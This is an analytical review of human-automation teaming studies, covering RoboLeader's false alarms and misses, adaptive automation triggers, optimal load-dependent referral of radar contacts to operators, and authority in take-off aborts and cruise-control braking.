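The percentages are misleading for the versions prone to misses. The "60%" version dealt with only two events in ten. The labels would be correct if each mission also included ten uneventful moments when RoboLeader rightly stayed silent (making 12 right out of 20 for the "60%" version and 18 out of 20 for the other), but Chen and Barnes do not describe any. As with the FAA's conflict software, an aid's calculated reliability depends heavily on how many correct silences one counts.

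The next table shows how people did with each kind of error, averaged over both levels of reliability and both crowd densities.

| Task | RoboLeader prone to false alarms | RoboLeader prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Route changes handled correctly | 97% | 71% |
| Insurgents found | 84% | 59% |
| Situation awareness questions correct | 20% | 35% |
| Time to reset a gauge | 4.2 s | 3.6 s |
| Spoken questions correct | 84% | 85% |

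The first three differences are statistically significant, and the last two are not. Higher reliability also led to more correct route changes and lower workload ratings. Misses hurt performance more than false alarms did, both on the task that RoboLeader supported and in the search for insurgents. In the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alarms had done at least as much harm as misses.

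The comparison is not quite fair, because people with the miss-prone versions had twice as many real events to handle and had to find some of them without help. Chen and Barnes argue that this extra work was not the main reason these people found fewer insurgents. People found about as many insurgents when RoboLeader left eight routes to them as when it left two, and in the first experiment, planning six routes by hand did not reduce the number of targets found. Chen and Barnes think the main reason was having to watch the map constantly for events that RoboLeader might have missed. The miss-prone groups also had better situation awareness, which fits this explanation because people who keep checking the map should know more about what is on it. But nobody recorded where the participants looked, so the explanation is an inference.

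Every group in this experiment used RoboLeader, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the four versions was better than working without it, but it does allow a rough comparison with automation alone. People using the 90% version prone to misses handled 76% of route changes correctly, while RoboLeader had proposed routes for 80% of the events. If the proposals were good and the robots had followed them without approval, the system would have done slightly better on this task than it did with a person approving them, even if nobody had looked for the two events RoboLeader missed. A gap of four percentage points among ten people doesn't show that approval was harmful, but the people approving routes clearly weren't catching many errors.

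The 60% version prone to misses, by contrast, would have handled only two events in ten by itself, whereas people using it handled about two-thirds. Operators were needed to find the events it missed, but not necessarily to approve the two routes that RoboLeader proposed. A sensible design might let a good planner act on its own proposals and ask the operator to look only for what it missed. With the versions prone to false alarms, robots would then make one or four unnecessary detours per mission, depending on the version. That may be acceptable on an empty road, but not if a detour takes a robot past an enemy position.

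### When a false alarm is cheap to check

RoboLeader's false alarms were easy to recognise. Every real event put an icon on the map, a red square for a hostile area or a blue one for a high-priority area, so a new route proposed without an icon was unnecessary. To catch false alarms, the operator had to check the map only when RoboLeader proposed a route, and knew roughly where to look. When RoboLeader missed an event, nothing prompted the operator, who could find it only by continually looking for new icons.

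A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an aid makes $n$ proposals during a mission and each takes $k$ seconds to check. Guarding against misses instead requires a glance of $g$ seconds every $T$ seconds throughout a mission of length $M$. The two costs in attention are

$$\text{checking proposals} = nk \qquad \text{looking for misses} = \frac{gM}{T}$$

If each check takes 5 seconds, checking nine proposals in a 30-minute mission takes 45 seconds. Glancing at the map for 2 seconds every 20 seconds takes 180 seconds, four times as long. An operator who knows that the aid sometimes misses events has to keep glancing at the map whether the aid misses two events or eight, unless a better record persuades the operator to look less often. This could be why the search for insurgents suffered about equally with both miss-prone versions of the aid.

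False alarms become worse than misses if each check takes more than 20 seconds, or if there are more than 36 proposals in the half hour. Checks took more effort in the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, and the students there also kept looking for misses, so both kinds of error seem to have added to their work. RoboLeader's users reported similar levels of trust whichever kind of error it made.

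Screen layout also matters. Chen and Barnes compare their results with an earlier tank simulation by Chen and Terrence (2009), in which the gunnery and robot displays were on separate monitors. In that simulation, people who said they were good at controlling their attention often disregarded an aid that was prone to false alarms, but such people did not do so with RoboLeader, where everything was on one monitor. Chen and Barnes suggest that this was because the single monitor made the aid easier to check. If they are right, a designer could make false alarms much less harmful by putting the evidence next to the proposal, without improving the planner.

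### Differences between operators

Misses also widened the gap between operators. With the miss-prone 60% version, people with high spatial ability handled 74% of route changes, and people with low spatial ability handled 56%. Spatial ability, which the researchers measured with two tests, is skill at tasks such as imagining how an object looks from another side. With the same version, people who rated themselves high in attentional control, the ability to focus and shift attention at will, handled 73% of route changes, and those who rated themselves low handled 60%. With the miss-prone 90% version, both of these groups handled 76%.

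The person's error rate in the cost rule depends on workload, but apparently also on who is working and what kind of mistakes the automation makes. A developer who tests a miss-prone planner with the most skilled operators could easily conclude that people will make up for its misses, and then find that ordinary operators do not.

The individual figures are uncertain, however, because each version had only ten people, which leaves roughly five on either side of each comparison. The measure of attentional control is a self-report questionnaire, and *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* mentions an earlier study in which its scores were only somewhat weakly related to some measures of multitasking. The questionnaire would be a poor basis for deciding which soldier gets the robots. The evidence for spatial ability is better, because people who scored well on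 the spatial tests also found more targets in both RoboLeader experiments.

### How much of the work to automate

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, varied how much RoboLeader did instead of how often it erred. Thirty people each acted as a vehicle commander leading a convoy made up of a drone, an unmanned ground vehicle and the commander's own vehicle. They had to keep the right distances between the vehicles, change the route when necessary, and watch for armed people and vehicles on cameras covering all directions.

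Each person did the job under three conditions. In the manual condition, RoboLeader gave no help. In the semi-autonomous condition, it kept the vehicles at the right distances. In the condition Wright and colleagues call fully autonomous, it also proposed route changes, but carried them out only after the commander approved. So the highest level of automation for routes was management by consent, about halfway down the ten-level scale.

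| | Manual | Spacing automated | Spacing automated, routes proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats detected | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| False reports of threats | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Situation awareness questions correct | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 69 | 55 | 47 |

Automating the spacing raised threat detection by nearly 11 percentage points. Adding route proposals made the job feel even easier but did not help people find more threats. The differences in situation awareness could easily be due to chance. An eye tracker showed that people looked at the camera pictures more often, and for longer at a time, when they used RoboLeader, so they seem to have used the attention they saved to search for threats.

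The result makes sense because the two kinds of help replace different work. Keeping vehicles apart requires constant small corrections, and software that makes them without asking removes the whole chore. Route changes are occasional, and a proposal still interrupts the commander, who has to look at the map and decide. An overloaded gunner or commander may benefit more from complete automation of one dull task than from advice on a more interesting one.

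The best level of automation also differed between people. Commanders who scored low on a test of spatial orientation detected more threats with each increase in automation. High scorers detected the most when RoboLeader managed only the spacing. When it also proposed routes, their detection rate fell to about that of the low scorers. In the manual condition, high scorers answered 84% of the situation awareness questions correctly, compared with 57% for low scorers. With RoboLeader's help, low scorers came close to the high scorers, whose situation awareness did not improve.

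One possible explanation is that people who find navigation easy lose track of the mission when software navigates for them, but the experiment did not test this directly. The effect also appeared with only one of the two spatial tests, and not with the one in which people compare pictures of rotated cubes. Wright and colleagues ran many comparisons, so some were bound to look significant by chance. The finding is a good reason to let operators try more than one level, but it's too weak to justify assigning levels by test score.

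### Automation that switches on when performance drops

How much help a person needs can also change during a mission. A commander who manages well on a quiet road may struggle two minutes later. Adaptive automation adjusts how much it does as the mission proceeds. In terms of the cost rule, the goal is to keep the workload $w$ low enough that the person still answers the remaining questions quickly and accurately.

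Such a system needs a trigger. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list these possibilities:

- a critical event, such as the start of an attack, which turns on all of an aircraft's defences
- a drop in the operator's measured performance
- a physiological sign that the operator is overloaded
- a model that predicts when operators will be overloaded
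- some combination of these

An event trigger can act immediately, but it works only in situations the designers anticipated and doesn't take the operator's state into account. A model has a similar weakness, because it is the same for all operators. Physiological signs avoid this problem in principle. In the convoy experiment, people's pupils were larger on average in the manual condition, as expected if it demanded more effort, but pupil size was not correlated with the workload individuals reported. A system that used pupil size would probably have to learn each operator's normal range first.

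Parasuraman and colleagues chose performance as the trigger. Sixteen people supervised a drone and a ground robot in twelve simulated five-minute missions. They had to identify 20 targets from the drone's pictures, with 6 seconds for each, and send the ground robot onward after each of seven stops. They also listened for their own radio call sign and answered questions about the mission. Eight times per mission, an icon on the map jumped to a new position, and participants were to press the space bar if they noticed. In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, people had caught only 13% of these changes when the ground robot was flashing for attention, and 35% when they were working on the drone's targets.

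The aid was a target recogniser that took over the identification of the drone's targets. In the manual condition it never came on. In the fixed condition it always came on halfway through the mission. In the adaptive condition it followed this rule:

1. Record whether the participant notices each of the first four icon changes.
2. After the fourth change, about two and a half minutes into the mission, calculate the share noticed.
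3. If the share is below 50%, announce the recogniser by voice and text and switch it on.
4. Otherwise leave the participant to identify targets by hand.
5. Make no further checks, so that the recogniser stays on or off until the mission ends.

The table gives the results for the second half of the mission, except for workload, which participants rated at the end.

| | Manual | Fixed | Adaptive |
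|---|---|---|---|
| Icon changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Situation awareness questions correct | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both forms of automation were much better than none. Adaptive automation was significantly better than fixed automation for noticing changes and for workload, but not for situation awareness. People in the adaptive condition also answered more of their radio calls. Parasuraman and colleagues report the gain in noticing changes over fixed automation as 54% in one place and 34% in another. Calculated from the two scores in the table, the gain is about 35%.

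The switching rule is unlikely to have produced this gain. It left the aid off in only 4 of the 64 adaptive missions. In the other 60, the aid came on at the same moment and with the same announcement as in the fixed condition. Excluding the participants who had gone without help did not change the results, which makes the rule an even less likely cause. The difference could be due to chance or to something about the adaptive condition that the paper does not describe. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the recogniser helps, but very little evidence that it helps more when it comes on only after performance drops.

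Parasuraman and colleagues also report that the aid narrowed the gap between participants. In the easier missions, three people at first noticed enough changes to go without it, and the other thirteen caught up with them in the second half. But the rule selected those three for doing well on only four changes. People selected for a short run of good results tend to do less well afterwards, so the gap would probably have narrowed somewhat without the aid.

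The experiment did not test the obvious alternative of leaving the recogniser on for the whole mission, and the paper gives no error rate for the recogniser. If it made few errors, there was no reason to make anyone wait for it. Adaptive automation makes sense only if there is a reason to keep it off some of the time, such as errors the operator would catch or skills the operator would otherwise lose.

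### Late and mistaken triggers

A performance trigger cannot activate until performance has suffered. In this experiment, participants worked without help for two and a half minutes, half of the mission, while the software collected its four observations. That delay is acceptable in a simulation, but a real gunner could miss an attacker in that time.

Four observations are also too few to judge a person reliably. If each change is an independent test, someone who normally notices 60% of changes has an 18% chance of noticing no more than one in four and getting help they don't need. Someone who normally notices only 30% has a 35% chance of noticing at least two and getting no help. Waiting for all eight changes, with the same threshold, would cut that 35% to about 19%, but the mission would be over by then. A designer who wants an earlier trigger therefore has to accept more errors or find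 something that can be measured more often.

The software recorded when an icon moved, but participants had to press a key to show that they had noticed. A working system would need a similar signal from the operator. Asking for it would give an overloaded person another small task, which the busiest operators would be the most likely to ignore.

The kind of aid the trigger switches on also matters. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a simulated battle in which Rovira and colleagues compared aids that were right 80% or 60% of the time. Participants chose an enemy unit to attack and a friendly unit to attack it with. One aid only listed the possible pairs with data such as distances, while the others ranked the pairs or recommended the best ones. Recommendations improved decisions more than the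 list did when the aid was right, but when it was wrong, accuracy fell sharply only for people with recommendations. The fall was larger with the more reliable aid, presumably because people had less reason to check it.

An adaptive system that switches on recommendations would deliver them when the operator is least able to check them. The target recogniser mostly avoids this because it lists what is there and leaves the operator to decide what to do. But if nobody will look at the list before the deadline, a recommendation that is right 80% of the time and takes effect automatically may still be better.

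### Who makes the switch

Even a well-timed switch can confuse an operator who does not expect it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo acknowledge Billings and Woods's 1994 criticism that adaptive automation may make a system less predictable. An operator who looks up from the radio may not know whether the software is identifying targets. If two people share the task, each could assume that the other, or the software, is doing it. The spoken announcement in the 2009 experiment addressed part of this problem, but it also took up some of the operator's attention.

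Switching an aid off is likely to be harder for the operator than switching it on, because the operator has to take back work they may have stopped following. Wright and colleagues cite research suggesting that high levels of automation make it harder to change tasks, because people have to find out the state of the system again before they can act. Advance warning reduces this difficulty but does not remove it. The experiment with the drone and ground robot tested only switching the aid on, since the recogniser never switched off during a mission.

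Letting the operator make the switch avoids most of the surprise. The operator knows what has changed and why, and can consider things the software cannot measure, such as a colleague's request for silence. But an overloaded operator has to notice the overload and then spend time on the controls. Many will put this off until the rush has passed.

*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) compares letting a person decide when to change a robot's level of automation with letting the robot decide. Participants guided a robot through a simulated office while doing a second task. At the lower level of automation they drove the robot by remote control, and at the higher level they only monitored it. When the robot decided when to switch, participants worked more efficiently and had a lower workload, but felt less aware of the situation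 than when they decided themselves.

This is evidence for letting the machine switch when the person is busy and only the task result matters. The loss of awareness matters if the same person may have to take over suddenly. However, the loss was in perceived awareness, and people can misjudge how much they know. Both arrangements involved a person throughout, so the comparison doesn't show how the robot would have done unsupervised.

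People sometimes prefer less automation when their workload increases. Gutman, Olatunji and Edan (2021) studied people assembling objects with a robot at two levels of automation and several levels of workload. The higher level of automation worked better when workload was low, but most participants preferred the lower level when the task became more complex. A preference is weaker evidence than a measured improvement, though this one is consistent with the results for convoy commanders with good spatial orientation, who detected more threats when RoboLeader did less.

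These results may differ from those with the target recogniser because the operators' workload came from a different source. If a person is busy with one task, automating another gives them more time for the first. If the person and the machine share a complicated task, more automation can add to the work, because the person has to understand what the machine is doing and fit their own actions around it. A trigger that only detects that an operator is struggling cannot distinguish these cases, so it could switch on the recogniser both for a gunner who has too many screens to watch and for one who is struggling because the recogniser's last three answers made no sense.

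## A radar operator who receives only the cases worth referring

The target recogniser in the drone and ground robot experiment took over either a whole task or none of it. Software can also split a task, deciding some cases itself and referring the rest to the operator. The basic cost rule took workload as given, but here each referral adds to the workload and may make the operator less accurate on the other referred cases.

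In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) worked out which cases to refer under these conditions and tested the answer on a simulated radar screen. Either the automation or the operator alone makes the single decision about each object on the screen, called a contact. The operator does not see recommendations or approve proposals.

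### The expected cost of each contact

The automation first examines every contact in a batch and calculates the posterior, which is the probability $p$ that the contact is hostile, given the data. Suppose 20% of contacts are hostile, and a certain radar reading comes from 40% of hostile contacts and 15% of harmless ones. Out of 100 contacts, 8 hostile and 12 harmless ones would give this reading, so $p$ is 8/20, or 0.4.

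Kaza and colleagues illustrate their method with a cost of 8 for a false alarm (treating a harmless contact as hostile), 12 for a miss and 0.5 for each referral. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the automation labels a contact harmless, the expected cost is $12p$, and if it labels the contact hostile, the expected cost is $8(1-p)$. It picks the cheaper label, so its expected cost is

$$\Gamma^a(p) = \min\{12p,\; 8(1-p)\}$$

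This cost peaks at 4.8 when $p$ is 0.4, and falls towards zero as the automation becomes surer either way.

The person's expected cost also depends on the task load $w$, which here is the number of contacts referred from the batch. Let $T(w)$ be the true positive rate, the share of hostile contacts that the person recognises at that load. Let $F(w)$ be the false positive rate, the share of harmless contacts that the person calls hostile. Then

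$$\Gamma^h(p,w) = 0.5 + 8(1-p)\,F(w) + 12p\,(1-T(w))$$

The referral index is the expected saving from giving the contact to the person:

$$R(p,w) = \Gamma^a(p) - \Gamma^h(p,w)$$

A hypothetical operator with little to do recognises 85% of hostile contacts and calls 5% of harmless ones hostile. For a contact with $p = 0.4$, the expected loss from referral is 1.46, made up of 0.5 for the referral itself, 0.24 for possible false alarms and 0.72 for possible misses. The index is therefore 4.8 − 1.46 = 3.34. If a heavier load changes the operator's rates to 65% and 25%, the expected loss rises to 3.38 and the index falls to 1.42.

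When $p$ is 0.05, this contact should stay with the automation, because its expected loss is 0.60 and the less loaded operator's is 0.97. More than half of the operator's figure comes from the referral itself. Referral to the less loaded operator lowers the expected loss when $p$ is between about 0.08 and 0.76. For the overloaded operator, the range shrinks to between 0.26 and 0.54.

### Choosing how many contacts to refer

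The algorithm searches for the best set of referrals as follows:

1. Take one possible load $w$ and look up the operator's error rates at that load.
2. Use those rates to calculate the index of every contact, and rank the contacts.
3. Add up the $w$ highest indices to get the total saving at that load.
4. Repeat this for every possible load, and refer the set with the largest saving.

Suppose five contacts appear and the operator can take at most four. The operator's rates are 85% and 5% with one or two contacts, 75% and 15% with three, and 65% and 25% with four.

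| Posterior $p$ | Automation's cost | Index at a load of 1 or 2 | Index at a load of 3 | Index at a load of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.37 | −1.19 | −2.01 |
| 0.15 | 1.80 | 0.69 | −0.17 | −1.03 |
| 0.30 | 3.60 | 2.28 | 1.36 | 0.44 |
| 0.40 | 4.80 | 3.34 | 2.38 | 1.42 |
| 0.60 | 3.20 | 1.46 | 0.42 | −0.62 |

Referring the best single contact reduces the expected loss by 3.34, the best two by 5.62, the best three by 4.16 and the best four by only 0.21. The system should therefore refer the two contacts at 0.4 and 0.3, which reduces the expected loss for the batch from 14.00 to 8.38.

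The contact at 0.6 stays with the automation even though the operator would handle it better. Referring it would reduce the loss on that contact by 0.42, but it would also raise the operator's load to three contacts, and the extra mistakes on the other two would add 1.88. A system that evaluated each contact separately would refer it and increase the total loss.

Kaza and colleagues prove that no other choice of contacts has a lower expected cost. The proof starts with the automation deciding everything. Referring a contact replaces the automation's cost with the person's, which lowers the total by the contact's index:

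$$\text{total cost} = \sum_{\text{all contacts}} \Gamma^a(p_k) \;-\; \sum_{\text{referred}} R(p_n, w)$$

The first sum does not depend on who decides which contacts. The operator's error rates depend only on the load, so at a fixed load each contact's index is the same whichever others are referred with it. Referring the $w$ contacts with the highest indices therefore gives the largest saving at a load of $w$. Comparing the best sets for every load then gives the best set overall. For 30 contacts, this means checking at most 31 loads instead of more than a billion possible sets.

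A simpler rule is to refer the contacts the automation is least sure about, those with $p$ closest to 0.5. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2021), in *Decision Referrals in Human-Automation Teams*, showed that this is optimal for a given load if hostile and harmless contacts are equally common, both kinds of error cost the same and the operator makes the best possible use of the evidence. In the example above, misses cost more than false alarms. The simpler rule would refer the contacts at 0.4 and 0.6 and save 4.80, whereas referring those at 0.4 and 0.3 saves 5.62.

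### Gains in simulation

Kaza and colleagues compared this policy with two others in simulation. A blind policy used the average accuracy of the automation and the operator to choose the best fixed number of referrals, but picked the contacts at random. A static policy also fixed the number, but picked the contacts with the highest indices. They drew 25 combinations of costs and noise levels at random and simulated 2,000 batches of 20 contacts for each. The full policy's cost was at least 15% lower than the blind policy's in all 25 combinations.

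The static policy did almost as well as the full one, so most of the gain came from picking the right contacts and very little from changing how many were referred in each batch. The best number did not vary much in this simulation, so adjusting it could matter more where some batches are much harder than others. Still, a constant load is probably better in many control rooms, because a changing load may itself cause stress and fatigue.

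The simulated operator was idealised in that it always used its evidence perfectly, even as that evidence became weaker under higher load. The blind policy is also a weak baseline, since few designers would refer contacts at random when the automation already has an estimate for each one.

### Experiments with people

Two experiments then tested the method on people. Participants clicked on dots on a simulated radar screen to see details such as speed, altitude and weapons, and followed a printed decision tree to label each contact hostile or non-hostile. Someone who followed the tree perfectly would correctly label 87% of hostile contacts and mislabel 4.6% of non-hostile ones.

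The first experiment measured how accuracy changed with load. Each of 28 participants completed 24 two-minute rounds, with 6, 9, 12 or 15 contacts per round. When time ran out, the software labelled any remaining contacts more or less by coin toss. Kaza and colleagues discarded the data of ten participants who had classified fewer than 55% of their contacts (about six per round on average). The error rates therefore describe people who kept up fairly well, and a real crew could reach its limit sooner.

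The measured rates were within 10 percentage points of those from a very simple model in which a person takes 12 seconds per contact, classifies up to ten by following the tree perfectly, and leaves the rest to the coin. The table compares the accuracy this model implies with that of the automation in the second experiment.

| Who decides | Hostile contacts recognised | Harmless contacts called hostile |
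|---|---|---|
| Person with up to 10 contacts | 87% | 4.6% |
| Person with 12 contacts | 81% | 12% |
| Person with 15 contacts | 75% | 20% |
| Automation | 81% | 18% |

In this model, the person is more accurate than the automation with ten contacts and less accurate with fifteen. But a difference of 10 percentage points is large compared with the gaps in the table, so the exact point where the automation becomes more accurate is uncertain. Real performance also seems to have dropped earlier than the model implies. If the person judged each of the first ten contacts with full accuracy, a blind policy with free referrals should send ten, but it sent only seven when using the measured rates.

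The second experiment compared the full policy with the blind one. Kaza and colleagues recruited 15 new participants and discarded one participant's data. They prepared 12 batches of 30 contacts and applied both policies to each batch, so each participant had 24 rounds, in random order. The penalties for errors were again 8 and 12, but referrals carried no penalty. The automation used a simpler decision tree than the participants did, as if it had access to less information. Over the 12 batches, the blind policy referred 84 contacts and the full policy referred between 70 and 100, so the operator had roughly the same workload under both.

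The full policy had lower costs (paired t-test, t = 25.61). With 14 participants, this means that the average gain was nearly seven times its standard deviation between people, so the gain was extremely consistent. The t-value does not measure how much the cost fell. The 15% figure comes from the simulation and does not measure the gain with real operators.

Some of this consistency probably comes from the design. The participants apparently all worked on the same 12 batches, and the automation usually decided more than 20 of the 30 contacts in each, making the same errors for everyone. So the result would probably hold for other people working on these batches, but 12 batches are much weaker evidence that it would hold for other radar traffic.

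Kaza and colleagues also report a t-value of 4.99 for a "worst-case" test. As they describe it, the test adds a standard deviation to the blind policy's cost and subtracts one from the full policy's. This favours the full policy, whereas a real worst-case test would subtract from the blind policy's cost and add to the full policy's.

### Whether the operator was worth including

Both policies in the second experiment had to refer at least six contacts per batch to an operator. The experiment therefore compared two ways of using an operator and did not test the automation alone or a person alone.

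The accuracies of the two decision trees allow a rough comparison with automation alone. On a contact picked at random, a person who follows the tree perfectly reduces the penalty by 0.72 on average if the contact is hostile and by 1.07 if it is harmless. The person is therefore worth including if referrals carry no penalty, but if each referral carried a penalty of 1.1, about a seventh of the penalty for a false alarm, blind referral would be worse than leaving everything to the automation.

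Selecting which contacts to refer leaves a much larger margin for interrupting an operator who has other duties. When $p$ is 0.4, the same person saves nearly 4, so the referral would be worthwhile even if the interruption lost 3. However, the participants only had to classify contacts. A radar operator who is also talking to pilots might reach the limit well before ten contacts.

### Harder contacts and tired operators

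The method assumes that the operator's error rates are the same for referred contacts as for other contacts. This was reasonable in the experiment by Kaza and colleagues because they gave participants contacts of similar difficulty. In other settings, a case that is hard for the machine may also be hard for the person, as with the tunnel robot's fogged camera.

*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) studied experts who checked statements against non-disclosure agreements. On cases the AI had got wrong, the experts' F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was only 34.2%. Referral could still help, because the AI alone would have got all of those cases wrong. The paper estimates that perfect referral would raise the combined score from 88.7% to 92.6% and take 14 hours of expert time, instead of the 123 needed to review everything.

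Perfect referral requires software to identify exactly which of its answers are wrong. A real system can only estimate this, so it would also refer some cases that it had right, and the experts might change some of those to wrong answers. A designer should measure the operator's accuracy on the kind of cases the system will refer.

Accuracy may also depend on what the operator did earlier. The radar participants could rest between rounds, which many operators cannot do. Allan and colleagues studied nurses on a medical telephone helpline, who could be cautious and refer a caller to another health professional the same day. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2023), the odds of such a referral rose by 5.5% with each call since the nurse's last break, so they would be about 71% higher after ten calls. The nurses' total workload since the start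 of the shift had no significant effect.

Doctors seem to have changed in the opposite direction. Ye, Yi and Zhong, in *Decision Fatigue in Physicians*, analysed 240,000 emergency department visits and found that when doctors had more patients, they admitted a smaller share of them to hospital. More patients then came back or died. A rush also fills beds, so tiredness may not explain the whole drop in admissions. But a heavy load can apparently lead to more false alarms in one job and more misses in another, so a designer cannot assume that both rates get worse together.

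This can change which contacts the system should refer. Suppose a tired operator becomes more cautious, recognising 95% of hostile contacts but calling 30% of harmless ones hostile. The index falls from 2.28 to 1.24 for the contact at 0.3, but only from 1.46 to 1.38 for the contact at 0.6, which is now the better one to refer.

Several newer methods try to adapt to such changes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for how much work the person has already done and sets upper and lower limits on how much they receive. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) learns during operation who is good at which cases, within limits on how many each can take. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) includes a test in which experts drift between perfect accuracy and guessing. Learning during operation requires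 feedback, but a radar crew may never find out whether a contact it ignored was harmless.

### Wrong probabilities and related contacts

The automation's probabilities also have to be right. About 5% of the contacts to which it assigns a $p$ of 0.05 should actually be hostile. If 20% are hostile, the automation keeps these contacts because it calculates an expected cost of 0.60 for each, when the real expected cost is 2.40. Referring one to the less loaded operator in the example would have reduced the expected cost by 1.22.

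Good probabilities were easy to get in the radar experiment because the automation's decision tree sorted contacts into six groups, and the researchers could work out how often hostile and harmless contacts ended up in each. But outside a simulation, an opponent may learn which behaviour looks harmless and imitate it.

Some systems have only a model's stated confidence to start from. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes a method that learns how accurate a language model is at each level of confidence, instead of assuming that the stated confidence is correct. This helps only if accuracy differs between the levels, and it did not for the models that Pathak and Krishna tested. With nothing else to distinguish the cases, all would get roughly the same index, and the system would in effect choose among them at random.

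The calculation also treats contacts as unrelated. Four aircraft flying in close formation are probably all hostile or all harmless, so one careful look by the operator might be enough to classify all four. The index doesn't account for this, so the operator could receive four cases instead of one. A designer could group such contacts first and treat each group as a single case.

### What the operator sees

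Kaza and colleagues assume that the operator does not see the automation's evidence and does not take the referral itself into account. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) supports withholding the evidence but not disregarding the referral. Participants in that study judged images that a model had deferred to them. They were right in 57.8% of cases when they saw the model's prediction and in 60.2% when they did not. They were more accurate when they knew that the model had deferred (60.4%) than when they did not (57.4%), perhaps because they expected a difficult image and concentrated harder.

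The differences are only two or three percentage points, and the researchers had chosen images on which the model was right half the time. It obviously makes sense to hide predictions that are no better than chance. People might benefit from seeing a more accurate model's predictions, although Bartlett and McCarley's participants gave a good aid too little weight. In either case, it seems sensible to tell the operator that a contact was referred because the automation's confidence was low, since the message takes almost no time to read.

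### Contacts left unfinished

Labelling unfinished contacts by coin toss makes overload look worse than it needs to be. In the simple model, a person with 15 contacts finishes ten and leaves five. With random labels for those five, 75% of hostile contacts overall are recognised and 20% of harmless ones are called hostile. Keeping the automation's labels for those five instead would give about 85% and 9%. Kaza and colleagues say they chose random labels for convenience and that a real application could do something else.

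A real system should almost certainly keep the automation's label until the operator replaces it. The operator could then receive contacts in order of referral index and work down the list until time ran out. Sending a few too many contacts would do little harm, unless a long list made the operator rush the ones at the top.

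## Decisions with a deadline: take-off, plant faults and office assistants

A radar system can keep the automation's label on a contact until the operator has time to replace it, but some decisions have a deadline. A pilot who takes too long to abandon a take-off no longer has enough runway to stop, and an office worker who takes too long to cancel a meeting keeps colleagues waiting. In such cases, a designer has to choose whether the machine should ask a person at all and, if so, how long it should wait for an answer.

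### An engine failure during take-off

When an engine fails during the take-off run, the pilot can either brake or continue into the air and make an emergency landing. The standard rule is to brake if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and otherwise to continue, because there may not be enough runway left to stop. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and other conditions.

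This rule is simple, but Inagaki (2003) explains in *Adaptive Automation* that a pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether to stop, and pull back the throttles. An aircraft gaining 4 knots per second goes from 6 knots below V1 to V1 in only 1.5 seconds. The alert may also be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms similar to those of an engine failure. According to Inagaki, there are reports every year of pilots who wrongly abandoned a take-off and ran off the end of the runway.

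Inagaki analysed this decision with a probability model. It includes false alerts, a pilot who may misjudge the situation or hesitate, and costs for wrong and late decisions. He calculated the expected loss once an alert has sounded, and reached three conclusions about who should have authority:

- far below V1, the pilot should decide
- almost at V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed
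- at speeds in between, the better choice depends on the situation

An invented example shows how the choice between computer and pilot depends on the aircraft's speed. Suppose that half of all alerts are false and that an unnecessary stop counts as a loss of 5. Continuing from below V1 with a failed engine counts as a loss of 100, and so does starting to brake after V1. A computer that stops the aircraft at every alert below V1 has an average loss of 2.5. A pilot with plenty of time recognises 80% of the false alerts and wrongly continues in 1% of real failures, for an average loss of 1. If the same pilot hesitates close to V1 and brakes too late in 5% of cases, the average loss rises to about 6. The computer becomes the better choice once the pilot brakes too late in more than about 1.5% of cases.

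The computer in this example is less accurate than the pilot because it stops the take-off for every false alert. It is better near V1 only because it acts immediately. So a designer who compares the accuracy of the two without a time limit could easily give authority to the wrong one.

Inagaki describes his conclusions as proven, but he proves only that they follow from the model. The airspeed at which authority should pass to the computer depends on how often alerts are false and how often pilots hesitate. Engine failures just below V1 are rare, so a designer would probably have to estimate how often pilots hesitate from flight simulators, where pilots may be expecting a failure.

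### A clearer message for the pilot

A less drastic solution is to make the pilot's decision easier. Modern cockpit displays show the message "Engine failure", which means "stop" before V1 and "continue" after it. The pilot has about a second to work out which applies, and sometimes gets it wrong. Inagaki argues that pilots could keep authority throughout the take-off only if the display showed "Go" or "Abort" instead.

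Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, tested such messages and found them more effective than a conventional display. But Inagaki reports that decisions were still less accurate with the better display than when authority could pass between the person and the computer. This result compares a person with a good aid to a mixed arrangement, so it does not show how a computer would do if it made every decision alone.

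Aircraft designers already prevent some bad decisions by delaying alarms. If an engine catches fire after V1, the fire bell stays silent until the aircraft reaches, for example, 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds have passed. The pilot should continue the take-off anyway, so an earlier alarm could do little except tempt the pilot to brake.

### A car that brakes if the driver does not

Drivers have even less time than pilots in some emergencies. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, studied adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the car ahead. Its ordinary brakes can slow the car at up to 0.2 g, or a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. If the car ahead brakes much harder than that, the system could do one of three things:

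- sound an alert and leave the braking to the driver
- sound an alert, then brake at 0.4 g if the driver has not responded within two seconds
- sound an alert and brake at 0.4 g immediately

The second design lets an attentive driver act and protects an inattentive one, but at 36 km/h a car travels 20 metres in those two seconds. The researchers' computer model includes a driver who completely trusts the cruise control and needs about three seconds to respond. For that driver, the two-second limit only delays the automatic braking.

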